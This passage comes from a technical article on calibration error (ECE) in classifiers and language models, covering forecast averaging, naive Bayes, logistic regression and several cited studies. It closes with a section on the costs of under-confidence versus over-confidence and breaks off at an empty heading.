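| Very many | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.102 |

With very many signals, 80% of them point to the right class in every case, so the average always gives that class a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The forecaster has the worst ECE in the table because it is always right but only 68% confident.

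Averaging can still help when the individual forecasts are over-confident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports Hora's finding that it can improve calibration in this case, because the dilution offsets the over-confidence. If each of the three forecasters states 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, each one alone has an ECE of 0.15. Their average is 0.95 when the signals agree and 0.65 when they split, which is still under-confident, but its ECE is only 0.09. Neural networks are often over-confident, so averaging several of them may well lower the ECE, whereas averaging well-calibrated forecasters would raise it.

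Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the forecasts and then recalibrate the average. They pass it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape they fit to data. They illustrated the method with a simulation and with rain forecasts, including those of the US National Weather Service. In the three-signal example, any curve that turns 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.985 (and, symmetrically, 0.4 into 0.2 and 0.2 into 0.015) gives exactly the correct combination. Averaging loses no information here, because the average still differs between unanimous and split cases. The averaged and correct forecasts rank all cases identically, so both have an AUC of 0.94.

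### Counting the same evidence more than once

Multiplying the odds by 4 for each signal was correct because the signals made independent mistakes. The naive Bayes classifier multiplies the odds in the same way for any set of features, assuming that they are independent within each class. When they are not, its confidence can exceed its accuracy.

Suppose the three signals are copies of one signal. The copies always agree, so the classifier multiplies the odds by 64 in favour of one class and gives that class a probability of 0.985. Its accuracy is 80% however many copies there are, so its ECE with three copies is 0.185. Its Brier score is 0.194, worse than the 0.16 of the forecaster who used the signal once. Its confidence is 0.941 with two copies and 0.999 with five, and the ECE approaches 0.2 as more copies are added.

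The four models built from these signals compare as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Average of three calibrated forecasts | 0.896 | 0.704 | −0.192 | 0.192 | 0.94 | 0.122 |
| Correct combination of three signals | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.085 |
| One signal counted three times | 0.800 | 0.985 | +0.185 | 0.185 | 0.80 | 0.194 |

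The model that counts one signal three times has a slightly lower ECE than the average of three forecasts. But it makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, compared with 104 for the average, and it is 98.5% confident in each mistake. I find this the clearest case against choosing between models by ECE alone.

Exact copies are rare, but the same thing happens whenever features overlap. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) shows that when a classifier receives a fourth feature perfectly correlated with its first, the first feature has twice the influence of the others. The paper proposes selecting a subset of the features that leaves out highly correlated ones.

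Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, explain that naive Bayes probabilities are typically too close to 0 or 1 because features tend to be positively correlated. The method still usually ranks cases well, so it can classify well even when its probabilities are poor. To correct the probabilities without changing the classifier, they sort the training cases by score and divide them into ten groups of equal size. For a new case, they report the fraction of positives in the group where its score falls.

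The effect is especially strong in text, because naive Bayes treats each word of a document as separate evidence. Once an article has mentioned a goalkeeper and a penalty, though, the word "referee" adds little information. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* gives evidence that the classifier's probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer.

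Most real overlap is partial. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines many indicators as if they were independent and acknowledges the risk of double-counting. It illustrates partial overlap with newspapers. Two newspapers that took a story from the same wire report are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two newspapers with independent sources.

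Partial overlap can also raise accuracy and ECE together. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier receives all three independent signals, but the first one appears twice in its data, perhaps because two columns record the same measurement in different units. The classifier now multiplies four factors of 4 or 1/4. In 1,000 cases:

- All three signals agree in 520 cases. The odds are 256 to 1, a confidence of 0.996, and the classifier is right in 512.
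- The first signal agrees with exactly one of the others in 320 cases. The odds are 16 to 1, a confidence of 0.941, and the classifier is right in 256, or 80%.
- The second and third signals both contradict the first in 160 cases. The evidence cancels, the classifier gives 0.5, and a coin toss is right in 80.

Accuracy rises from 0.80 with one signal to 0.848, and the Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.106. But the ECE rises from 0 to 0.051, almost all of it from the middle group. The last group adds nothing to the ECE, even though the classifier discards useful evidence there. The second and third signals are right in 128 of that group's 160 cases. The pair gives a "yes" in half of the 160 cases and a "no" in the other half, so the event happens in half of them, and a forecast of 0.5 is calibrated.

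### More features than the data can support

The classifiers so far were given the exact reliability of each signal. A real model has to estimate this from training data, and each extra feature adds another quantity to estimate. Logistic regression, the standard example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability with the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training chooses the weights that minimise the log loss, which is the average over the training cases of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

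A feature unrelated to the outcome will still correlate with it slightly in any finite training set. The fitted model gives the feature some weight, which improves its fit to the training cases but adds noise to its scores on new ones. This noise pushes the scores too far from zero. With thousands of training cases, one such feature has little effect, but the effects of many add up.

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* calculates how over-confident logistic regression becomes even when the model has the right form. The features are independent and normally distributed, the outcomes follow a logistic model, and training uses no regularization to limit the weights. Let d be the number of features and n the number of training cases, and let both grow with the ratio d/n fixed at some small value. The paper proves that at every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1,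 the model is over-confident by about C × d/n, where C is positive and depends on p and on the strength of the true signal. The ECE is also of order d/n. Halving the number of training cases therefore roughly doubles the over-confidence, as long as d/n is small.

The proof compares the list of fitted weights with the list of true weights, treating each as an arrow in d dimensions. When the model gives a probability p, the event actually happens with probability

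E[σ(r × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + L × sin θ × Z)],

where L is the length of the true arrow, r is L divided by the length of the fitted arrow, θ is the angle between the two, σ⁻¹(p) is the score that corresponds to p, and Z is a standard normal variable. A perfect fit has r = 1 and θ = 0, and the expression is then just p. If the fitted arrow is too long, r is below 1, and the true score is smaller than the model's. If the arrow points slightly the wrong way, the cosine shrinks the true score further, and the Z term spreads it out. The curve bends downward above 0.5, so spreading the score lowers the average probability as well.

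For example, suppose the true arrow has length 1 and the fitted one is 10% too long and 20 degrees off. When the model gives 0.9, its score is 2.197. The average true score is 2.197 × 0.94 / 1.1 = 1.88, which alone would give a probability of 0.867. The spread of true scores around that average lowers this by half a percentage point. The event therefore happens about 86% of the time, and the model is over-confident by about 0.04.

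In the classical theory of logistic regression, d stays fixed while n grows without limit, and the gap at any p shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The theorem instead keeps d/n fixed, and the gap is then in the direction of over-confidence. Simulations with 100 features and training sets of 400 to 10,000 cases gave over-confident models at every size, and the theoretical curves nearly matched the simulated ones. The setting is idealised, however. It also keeps the overall strength of the signal constant while d varies, so it describes spreading the same information over more features better than it describes adding a powerful new one. A powerful new feature raises accuracy, but estimating its weight also adds over-confidence.

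*The calibration failure you can predict before training*, a newsletter article by valeman, compares two logistic regressions. One had 50 features and 20,000 training cases, and the other had 200 features and 2,000 cases. The first passed a standard calibration test with a statistic of −0.63, where values between −1.96 and 1.96 are acceptable. The second scored 19.51 and was strongly over-confident. Because both the number of features and the number of cases changed, the comparison supports the importance of their ratio, d/n, more than it isolates the effect of adding features.

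When there are more features than training cases, logistic regression can usually separate the training set perfectly. Larger weights then always reduce the training loss, so the weights keep growing as training continues, and nearly all the predicted probabilities end up close to 0 or 1.

Fitted models aren't always over-confident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* replaces the logistic curve with one that bends upward just above the midpoint, and finds under-confidence there, but only for probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. Regularisation, which people use to prevent over-confidence, can cause under-confidence on a larger scale. The usual version keeps the weights small by adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. The larger λ is, the closer the probabilities stay to 0.5.

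The single feature from the start of this section shows what too large a penalty does. Code the reading as +1 when it is high and −1 when it is low, and let w be its weight. The model's confidence is then σ(w). Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

σ(w) = 0.9 − λw.

With no penalty, the confidence is 0.9, which is calibrated. It falls to 0.88 at λ = 0.01, about 0.78 at λ = 0.1, and 0.6 at λ = 0.74, the weak reaction that produced an ECE of 0.3. The under-confidence is exactly λw. Accuracy is 90% in every case because the penalty never changes the sign of the weight, so choosing λ by accuracy would not distinguish the calibrated model from the one with an ECE of 0.3.

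With many noisy features, the penalty improves the direction of the weights, which determines accuracy, and reduces their length, which affects only confidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* notes that the best penalty for accuracy may therefore differ from the best one for calibration.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separate the effect of extra parameters from the effect of extra information about each case, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their random-features model takes a case described by d numbers, passes them through p fixed random combinations followed by a nonlinear function, and trains a logistic regression on the results. Increasing p gives the classifier more weights to fit, but these p "features" contain no new information about the case, since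 they are all computed from the same d numbers. In ordinary logistic regression, the number of weights equals the number of inputs, so adding weights means adding inputs.

Clarté and colleagues fixed the training set at two cases per input dimension and increased the number of parameters, p. With almost no penalty, the test error showed the pattern called double descent. It peaked at the interpolation threshold, where the classifier first becomes able to separate the training cases perfectly, and fell again beyond it. Among the cases where the model gave a probability of 0.75, over-confidence also peaked near this threshold, at 0.25, the worst value they consider possible. The event then happened only half the time, so the model's confidence had no connection with the true probabilities. Past the peak, adding parameters improved calibration even though the number of training cases stayed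 the same, so the over-confidence of order d/n does not mean that every extra parameter makes calibration worse.

A well-chosen penalty removed the peak in the test error. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty to minimise mistakes, however, the calibration error still peaked, and the model stayed over-confident throughout. When they chose it to minimise the log loss, calibration was better, but the calibration error changed sign as p grew, from over-confidence to under-confidence. ECE alone would rise after the sign change, without showing that the model had passed through the calibrated point.

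The calibration error in this model is easy to reduce. Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the fewest mistakes and then applied temperature scaling, the correction that Nandakishore used on Laya. Temperature scaling leaves every yes-or-no prediction unchanged. The peak in the calibration error disappeared, and the gap at 0.75 fell to around 0.1%.

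## What experiments on real models show

Few experiments test directly whether ECE rises when a real model gains features. Most models must be retrained for each new set of features, so a change in ECE could come from either the retraining or the features. A language model takes features as text, so Cruz and colleagues could test the effect of features on ECE by adding them to the prompt, without changing the model.

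### Census features, two at a time

The data came from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. Cruz and colleagues turned each person's record into a short list of sentences and asked the model whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten features were available, including age, education, occupation, weekly working hours, place of birth and race. The test set held 160,000 people, 37% of whom earned more than $50,000.

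The question was multiple choice, with one option for each side of the $50,000 threshold. The score was the probability the model gave to "above $50,000" divided by the total probability it gave to both options, averaged over both orders of the options. The models received no training on the task. ECE was computed with ten equal-width bins of this score, which is the predicted probability of class 1.

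For the feature test, Cruz and colleagues started with two features and added two at a time in order of importance. They measured a feature's importance by how far the AUC fell when they shuffled its values among people. The first pair was place of birth and race, which carry little information about income. The AUC rose with each addition for every model except the two smallest, the 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma.

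ECE did not follow AUC. In the caption to their plot, Cruz and colleagues write that calibration gets worse for base models as features are added, while instruction-tuned models show no clear trend. (A base model has learned only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned one has had further training to follow requests.) In the text, they are more cautious and report no clear trend overall. Of the two model families in the plot, calibration seems to worsen for Mistral and stays roughly stable for Llama.

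With all ten features, some of the models scored as follows. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, is included for comparison and was trained on 1.5 million other records.

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
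| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B rank people equally well, and both have an accuracy of about 0.70. The base version is under-confident by 0.07 on average and the tuned version is over-confident by 0.22, so their mean confidences must be about 0.63 and 0.91.

One of the bin boundaries is at 0.5, so ECE can again be split into an under-confident part and an over-confident part. For the base version, the under-confident part is about (0.20 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.135 and the over-confident part is about 0.065. For the tuned version, the two parts are about 0.025 and 0.245.

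The spread of the scores also suggests that the base model is under-confident and that the tuned model can be over-confident. Cruz and colleagues report that, across feature sets, the standard deviation of Mixtral 8x7B's scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base version and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned version. For a calibrated forecast, the variance of the scores equals the variance of the outcome minus the Brier score. With 37% of people above the threshold, the outcome's variance is 0.233, so XGBoost's Brier score of 0.13 implies a variance of about 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The same calculation for a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.79 gives a standard deviation of about 0.23. Mixtral's AUC lies between the two, so calibrated scores with the same ranking should have a standard deviation of about 0.23 to 0.32. The base model's scores vary far less than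 this, and the tuned model's vary too much when their standard deviation reaches 0.41.

This would be expected if the base models learned to rank people better without moving their probabilities far enough, the pattern described in the previous section. But the paper does not establish that under-confidence caused the rise in ECE. Its feature test tracks only ECE and AUC, and it reports the signed gap only for the full set of ten features. The model with the reported gap of −0.07 is also a Llama, and calibration in that family stayed roughly stable.

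A second possible explanation is that all the scores drift to the wrong level, which also raises ECE on the class 1 probability. The base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.81 but an accuracy of only 0.38, almost exactly the share of people above $50,000. It must have scored nearly everyone above 0.5, when the average score should be 0.37. If added features push a model's scores upwards in this way, ECE rises whether or not the scores are spread too narrowly. Measuring the signed gaps at each step, together with the mean score, would distinguish the two explanations.

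The direction of the error also depended on how the researchers asked. When the prompt requested a number between 0 and 1 instead of a multiple-choice answer, base models tended towards over-confidence, while the tuned ones had roughly no bias. The ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and from 0.17 to 0.07 for the base Mixtral 8x7B, but rose from 0.20 to 0.27 for the base Llama 3 70B. The feature test used only the multiple-choice format, so its result may not carry over to stated probabilities.

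These language models all date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the feature test on newer ones. The closest later experiment, in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), uses other kinds of model to predict people's age, gender, household income and number of children from data about their movements. Richer feature sets generally improved the AUC, but simpler sets gave the lowest ECE in two of the four tasks. Some models were under-confident in certain confidence bins, both after adding features and after removing them. There is therefore some evidence that adding features raises ECE in practice, but it is limited, and the rise is far from universal.

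### More examples in the prompt

There is more evidence on a related kind of information, the solved examples used for in-context learning. The prompt contains a few of these examples before the question, and the model's parameters stay fixed. The examples carry information about the task, not the particular case, so they are not features in the sense used here. The comparison is still useful because they raise accuracy without retraining.

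Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave LLaMA models, an early open family from Meta, between zero and eight examples. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured ECE on the confidence in the answer, with ten bins. Four of the eight tasks for the 30-billion-parameter model show the range of outcomes:

| Task | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 8 examples | ECE with 0, 1 and 8 examples |
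|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.607, 0.930, 0.964 | 0.083, 0.163, 0.080 |
| CB (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.500, 0.696, 0.796 | 0.069, 0.312, 0.181 |
| Commonsense QA | 0.356, 0.589, 0.653 | 0.048, 0.232, 0.289 |
| AGNews (topic of a news story) | 0.370, 0.830, 0.855 | 0.261, 0.043, 0.047 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration when there are fewer than four examples. In their figures, most of the trade-off appears with the first example. Going from zero examples to one raised accuracy on all eight tasks and raised ECE on six. Going from one to eight raised accuracy on all seven tasks with results at eight, but ECE fell on four of them and rose on the other three.

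On SST-2 with one example, the model's ECE of 0.163 came mostly from under-confidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so an over-confident bin can't add more to the ECE than the fraction of all answers that are wrong and fall in that bin. At 93% accuracy, all the over-confident bins together add at most 0.07, so at least 0.093 comes from under-confident bins. The model could already classify most of the reviews correctly, but its probabilities were too low. With more examples the ECE fell back to 0.080, probably because confidence rose closer to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence mostly rose with the number of examples.

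On the four reasoning tasks, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found the models consistently over-confident when given four examples, with an ECE above 0.15. On Commonsense QA, nearly all predictions by the two larger models had a confidence above 0.8, while the largest was right 64% of the time. Adding examples raised accuracy on this task but raised confidence more. Accuracy and ECE rose on both tasks, but the two would need opposite corrections.

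A control experiment on the smallest model separates the effect of more information from the effect of more text. On SST-2, eight different examples gave an accuracy of 0.954 and an ECE of 0.064, while eight copies of a single example gave an accuracy of 0.820 and an ECE of 0.111. Repeating the example's text without its label gave 0.607 and 0.219, worse than one example on both measures.

Recalibration removed much of the rise. Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked poorly on LLaMA-2 7B, then tried a method that fits a curve to the model's probabilities and replaces each one with the average for its bin. Before this correction, the first example raised the ECE on SST-2 from 0.043 to 0.223. With a separate correction fitted for each number of examples, the ECE fell from 0.022 to 0.007. The model's answers contained the information needed for calibrated probabilities, even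 though its original probabilities were wrong.

### Two remedies for over-confidence at once

The clearest case of accuracy and ECE rising together because of under-confidence comes from image classification, although the networks there receive no new information about the image. Ensembles and mixup each make neural networks less over-confident. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, so a picture made of 70% cat and 30% ship has the label "70% cat, 30% ship". Training on these labels makes the network's predictions less confident.

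In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. They used three ways of building an ensemble, with five random starts for each. Adding Mixup, a data augmentation method, to the ensembles raised both accuracy and ECE every time.

Wen and colleagues then plotted the gap in each confidence bin for one type of ensemble on the 100-category set. They subtracted confidence from accuracy, the reverse of the order used here, so a positive value means under-confidence. Only the models trained with Mixup had positive values, and the Mixup ensemble's were larger than those of a single Mixup network. Averaging under-confident forecasts makes them more under-confident, as in the three-signal example. They saw a similar effect with label smoothing,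 which moves a fixed share of each training label from the correct class to the others. Label smoothing harmed the ensembles' calibration most when that share was 20% or more.

On ImageNet the effect was the same but very small. Adding Mixup to the ensemble raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and ECE from 2.0% to 2.1%.

The right fix depends on whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, which ECE does not show. After each pass through the training data, Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with confidence for each class on separate validation images, then applied Mixup in the next pass only to classes on which the model was over-confident. Easy classes such as cars and ships got Mixup in fewer than 10% of the passes, and hard ones such as cats and dogs in more than 80%. For one type of ensemble, this cut the ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary Mixup and lowered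 accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On ImageNet, the ECE fell to 1.5%.

The under-confidence was also specific to images like the training set. As Wen and colleagues corrupted the test images more heavily, the models moved towards over-confidence. A model that is under-confident on familiar data can be useful on unfamiliar data, but its under-confidence would only raise an ECE measured on familiar data.

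### Where higher accuracy goes with lower error

These cases are exceptions to the common pattern, in which ECE falls as accuracy rises. Most language models are over-confident, and for them each extra right answer narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured the strength of this pattern by comparing eight pairs of models or settings on five sets of questions, for 40 points in total. Three pairs were a small and a large model of the same family, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the other five were the same model with more and with less reasoning before it answers. Across the 40 points, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45), so a larger advantage in accuracy tended to come with a larger advantage in ECE.

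A correlation of this size allows for many exceptions, and it doesn't establish the cause. More accurate models may also be better at judging their own answers.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested newer families of image classifier on ImageNet and found that several of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. One of these was the Vision Transformer, which adapts a design from language models. Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that modern networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones, and others had taken this as a continuing trend.

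Within most families, though, the larger and more accurate models had the higher ECE. This rise is probably different from the one in the previous section, because it was clearest after temperature scaling had removed most of the average gap, leaving mostly miscalibration of other kinds. It was also small. In one comparison within the BiT family, the larger model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower and its ECE was only 0.009 higher. Minderer and colleagues calculated a penalty for using each model when a person can decline its uncertain predictions. The larger model had the lower penalty as long as no more than 70% of predictions were declined.

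Adding training data also gives a model more information, but it had no consistent effect on calibration when Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, while the smallest model's ECE after temperature scaling barely changed, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. On images unlike the training set, such as drawings and sculptures of the same objects, accuracy and calibration improved together.

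Even the sign of the relationship depended on the bins. With 15 bins of about 2,667 images, the more accurate BiT models had the higher ECE. With 5,000 bins of 8 images, they had the lower one. The reason is that chance adds more to the ECE of a less accurate model. Minderer and colleagues show that the squared gap in a bin of n predictions is too large, on average, by

(V[A] + V[C] − 2 Cov[A, C]) / n,

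where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the confidence, V is the variance and Cov the covariance. Take a perfectly calibrated bin in which every confidence is the same, so that only V[A] matters. At 70% accuracy V[A] is 0.21, and with 8 images the typical gap from chance alone is √(0.21 / 8) = 0.16. At 95% accuracy it is 0.08. With 2,667 images the two figures are 0.009 and 0.004, too small to hide a real difference of a few hundredths. A study that reports ECE falling with accuracy may therefore be reporting sampling noise if its bins hold only a handful of cases.

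### Comparing models at the same accuracy

If accuracy alone can change ECE, comparing two models' ECEs mixes differences in accuracy with differences in how they assign confidence. Yang and colleagues propose accuracy-controlled evaluation, which compares each pair of models in three ways to separate these effects.

The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models have identical accuracy on this subset, so any difference in ECE comes from their confidence. The subset contained 78% of the questions in the median comparison and never less than 55%.

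The distribution-aligned view keeps every question and reweights one model's answers to match the other's accuracy. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 75%. Each of A's right answers gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83, and each wrong answer gets 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5. A's weighted accuracy is then 75%. If A is always 80% confident, its ECE is 0.10 before reweighting and 0.05 after.

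In the candidate-aligned view, Yang and colleagues pool the two models' answers to each question, and both models rate how likely each answer in the pool is to be correct. This also shows whether a model favours its own answers.

Yang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: by asking for a number, by reading the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was right, and by counting how many of ten repeated runs gave the same answer. They looked for reversals, cases where the model with the better raw score had the worse score after alignment. The reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% in comparisons of small and large models, depending on the view, the metric and the way of measuring confidence. It reached 65% in comparisons of more and less reasoning, in the candidate-aligned view with repeated runs.

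At least one of the three views overturned the raw winner in 72% of the 120 comparisons by ECE. That figure slightly overstates the problem, since three views give three chances for a reversal. The instance-aligned and distribution-aligned views agreed in 79% of cases on whether there was a reversal, and reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution-aligned result by default and using the instance-aligned one as a check.

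Reweighting to equal accuracy can make a model look miscalibrated even if its confidence rose exactly in step with its accuracy as it gained features. Suppose A is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and B is always 75% confident and right 75% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0. Reweighting A to B's accuracy leaves A's confidence at 0.9 but lowers its accuracy to 0.75, so A gets an ECE of 0.15 and B looks better. Reweighting B to A's accuracy gives B an ECE of 0.15 and makes A look better. Accuracy-controlled evaluation therefore measures something narrower than calibration, which is whether two models differ in the confidence they assign to their right and wrong answers. Anyone who acts on the probabilities still needs to know the calibration at the model's actual accuracy.

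### Easy questions and hard ones

Over-confidence on average can hide under-confidence on the questions a model finds easy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, a signed gap of +0.09. They were over-confident on the logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their average score was 58.6%. On the science questions and the reading questions from the SAT, the US college admission test, all but the smallest model were consistently under-confident. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

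The six sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age of death. The model then states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables, so it has no sampling noise. For the 1-year range, the models were 34.2% confident and the true probability was 9.6%, a gap of +0.25. For the 20-year range, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%, a gap of −0.12. From the 1-year range to the 20-year range, the probability of being right rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by 46.

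Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence responding less to difficulty than accuracy does, which is also the condition for ECE to rise when an under-confident model gains features. They regressed over-confidence on difficulty, so a coefficient of 0 means confidence responds fully to difficulty and one near 1 means it hardly responds. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.73 for the six others. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, it was 0.996. Claude Haiku 3 was 79.8% confident on average against a true 53.0%, and its ECE was 0.267, so practically all of its error was over-confidence. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, was slightly under-confident overall, at 49.8% against 54.0%, with an ECE of 0.063.

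Models trained to state their confidence can still be under-confident on easy problems and over-confident on hard ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models whose reinforcement learning (training by reward) also covers the confidence they state. These models were under-confident on MATH-500, the easiest of three sets of mathematics problems. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 23.0 points on the harder MinervaMath and by 52.4 points on a set of open factual questions. A preliminary round of training on confidence statements reduced both the under-confidence and the over-confidence. On one set of reasoning problems, it cut the calibration error from 29.1% to 7.8%.

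These results suggest that ECE is most likely to rise on tasks that are already easy for a model, because the model tends to be under-confident on them before it gains a new feature. None of these studies tested this directly by adding features.

Few current models are under-confident on average over a whole benchmark. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports signed gaps for 12 language models on a set of standard tasks. Eleven were over-confident, by between 0.10 and 0.41, and a Claude model was under-confident by 0.025. The direction again depended on what the model was asked. When the estimate of success came from the model's rating of the effort a task required instead of its confidence, the Claude model's gap was −0.169. Two of the over-confident models also became under-confident, one moving from +0.168 to −0.193.

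## What under-confidence costs compared with over-confidence

ECE treats under-confidence and over-confidence alike. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much each error harms the people who use the model. A simple decision problem shows how the harm arises.

### Acting on an answer or sending it for review

Someone receives an answer from a model and can either act on it or pay r for a person to review it. Suppose that the review always finds the right answer, and that acting on a wrong answer costs e. If the answer is right with probability c, acting costs (1 − c)e on average, so it is cheaper than a review when

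c > 1 − r/e.

The value on the right is the user's threshold, which is 0.75 if a mistake costs four times as much as a review and 0.90 if it costs ten times as much.

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 cases and are right 80% of the time. The under-confident model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.65, and the over-confident model assigns 0.95. Their signed gaps (confidence minus accuracy) are −0.15 and +0.15, so both have an ECE of 0.15. Suppose also that the user treats the confidence as the probability that the answer is right.

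| Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Best policy and its cost | Extra cost with the cautious model | Extra cost with the sure model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | 0.50 | act, 400r | 0 | 0 |
| 3r | 0.67 | act, 600r | 400r | 0 |
| 4r | 0.75 | act, 800r | 200r | 0 |
| 10r | 0.90 | review, 1,000r | 0 | 1,000r |
| 15r | 0.93 | review, 1,000r | 0 | 2,000r |
| 25r | 0.96 | review, 1,000r | 0 | 0 |

Miscalibration does harm only when the decision threshold lies between the stated confidence and the true accuracy. The extra loss per case is then e times the distance from the threshold to the accuracy. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of rain when the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, which is an ECE of 0.2. This does no harm to someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least one half, because the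 true frequencies would lead to the same decisions.

Under-confidence can send many correct answers to review, as it did when Nandakishore tested the under-confident model Laya. The rule accepted any answer with a confidence of at least 0.70 and sent the rest to review. On 1,000 test decisions, only 18.8% of the released version's answers passed, and 99.5% of those were right. After recalibration, 67.2% passed, and 86.0% of those were right.

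A threshold of 0.70 suits a user for whom a mistake costs as much as 3.3 reviews. For that user, the released version costs about 815r per 1,000 decisions (812 reviews and one mistake), and the recalibrated version costs about 641r (328 reviews and 94 mistakes). At the same threshold, the released version would cost less if a mistake cost more than about 5.2 reviews, but a user with those costs should set a higher threshold. The recalibration overshot slightly, leaving a signed gap of +0.033, and 14% of accepted answers were wrong, against a target of 10%.

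### The argument that caution is safer

A needless review wastes at most r, but a mistake can cost any amount. In the example above, the cautious model's extra cost is at most 429r per 1,000 cases, while the sure model's approaches 3,000r as the cost of a mistake nears 20r.

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, argue for this view by analogy with target tracking, which estimates an object's position and velocity from noisy measurements. A tracker also outputs a variance for its estimates, which engineers check by dividing the squared error by that variance. An average above 1 means the tracker is over-confident, and below 1 means it is under-confident. Over-confidence can build up over time. A common algorithm, the extended Kalman filter, may give its earlier estimates too much weight against a new measurement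 and so drift away from the object.

Sumler and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges whether it is safe for an aircraft to land. They would rather it be uncertain than confident in a wrong answer, which could be fatal. Their proposed metric penalises over-confidence more heavily. In a yes-or-no problem, a single case's score can't fall below about −0.28 for under-confidence but has no upper limit for over-confidence. They accept that an under-confident model is over-cautious and statistically inefficient.

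The metric and ECE can lead to opposite conclusions. In the workshop version of the paper, Sumler and colleagues tested a network that predicts which telephone customers will cancel. It passed a calibration test based on ECE but failed the test based on the new metric, because some of its higher probabilities were over-confident. An ImageNet classifier with an ECE of 0.41 and mostly under-confident predictions failed the ECE test and passed the new one. That pass is weak evidence of safety, because the classifier scored 0.88 and a positive score normally indicates over-confidence. It passed because the cut-off for rejection was 4.13.

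The analogy with tracking is also incomplete. A tracker starts each estimate from its previous one, so its over-confidence affects later estimates. A classifier that judges each case separately has no such feedback. The argument about the relative harm of under-confidence and over-confidence still applies to the classifier, but it depends on reviews taking little effort.

### What caution can cost

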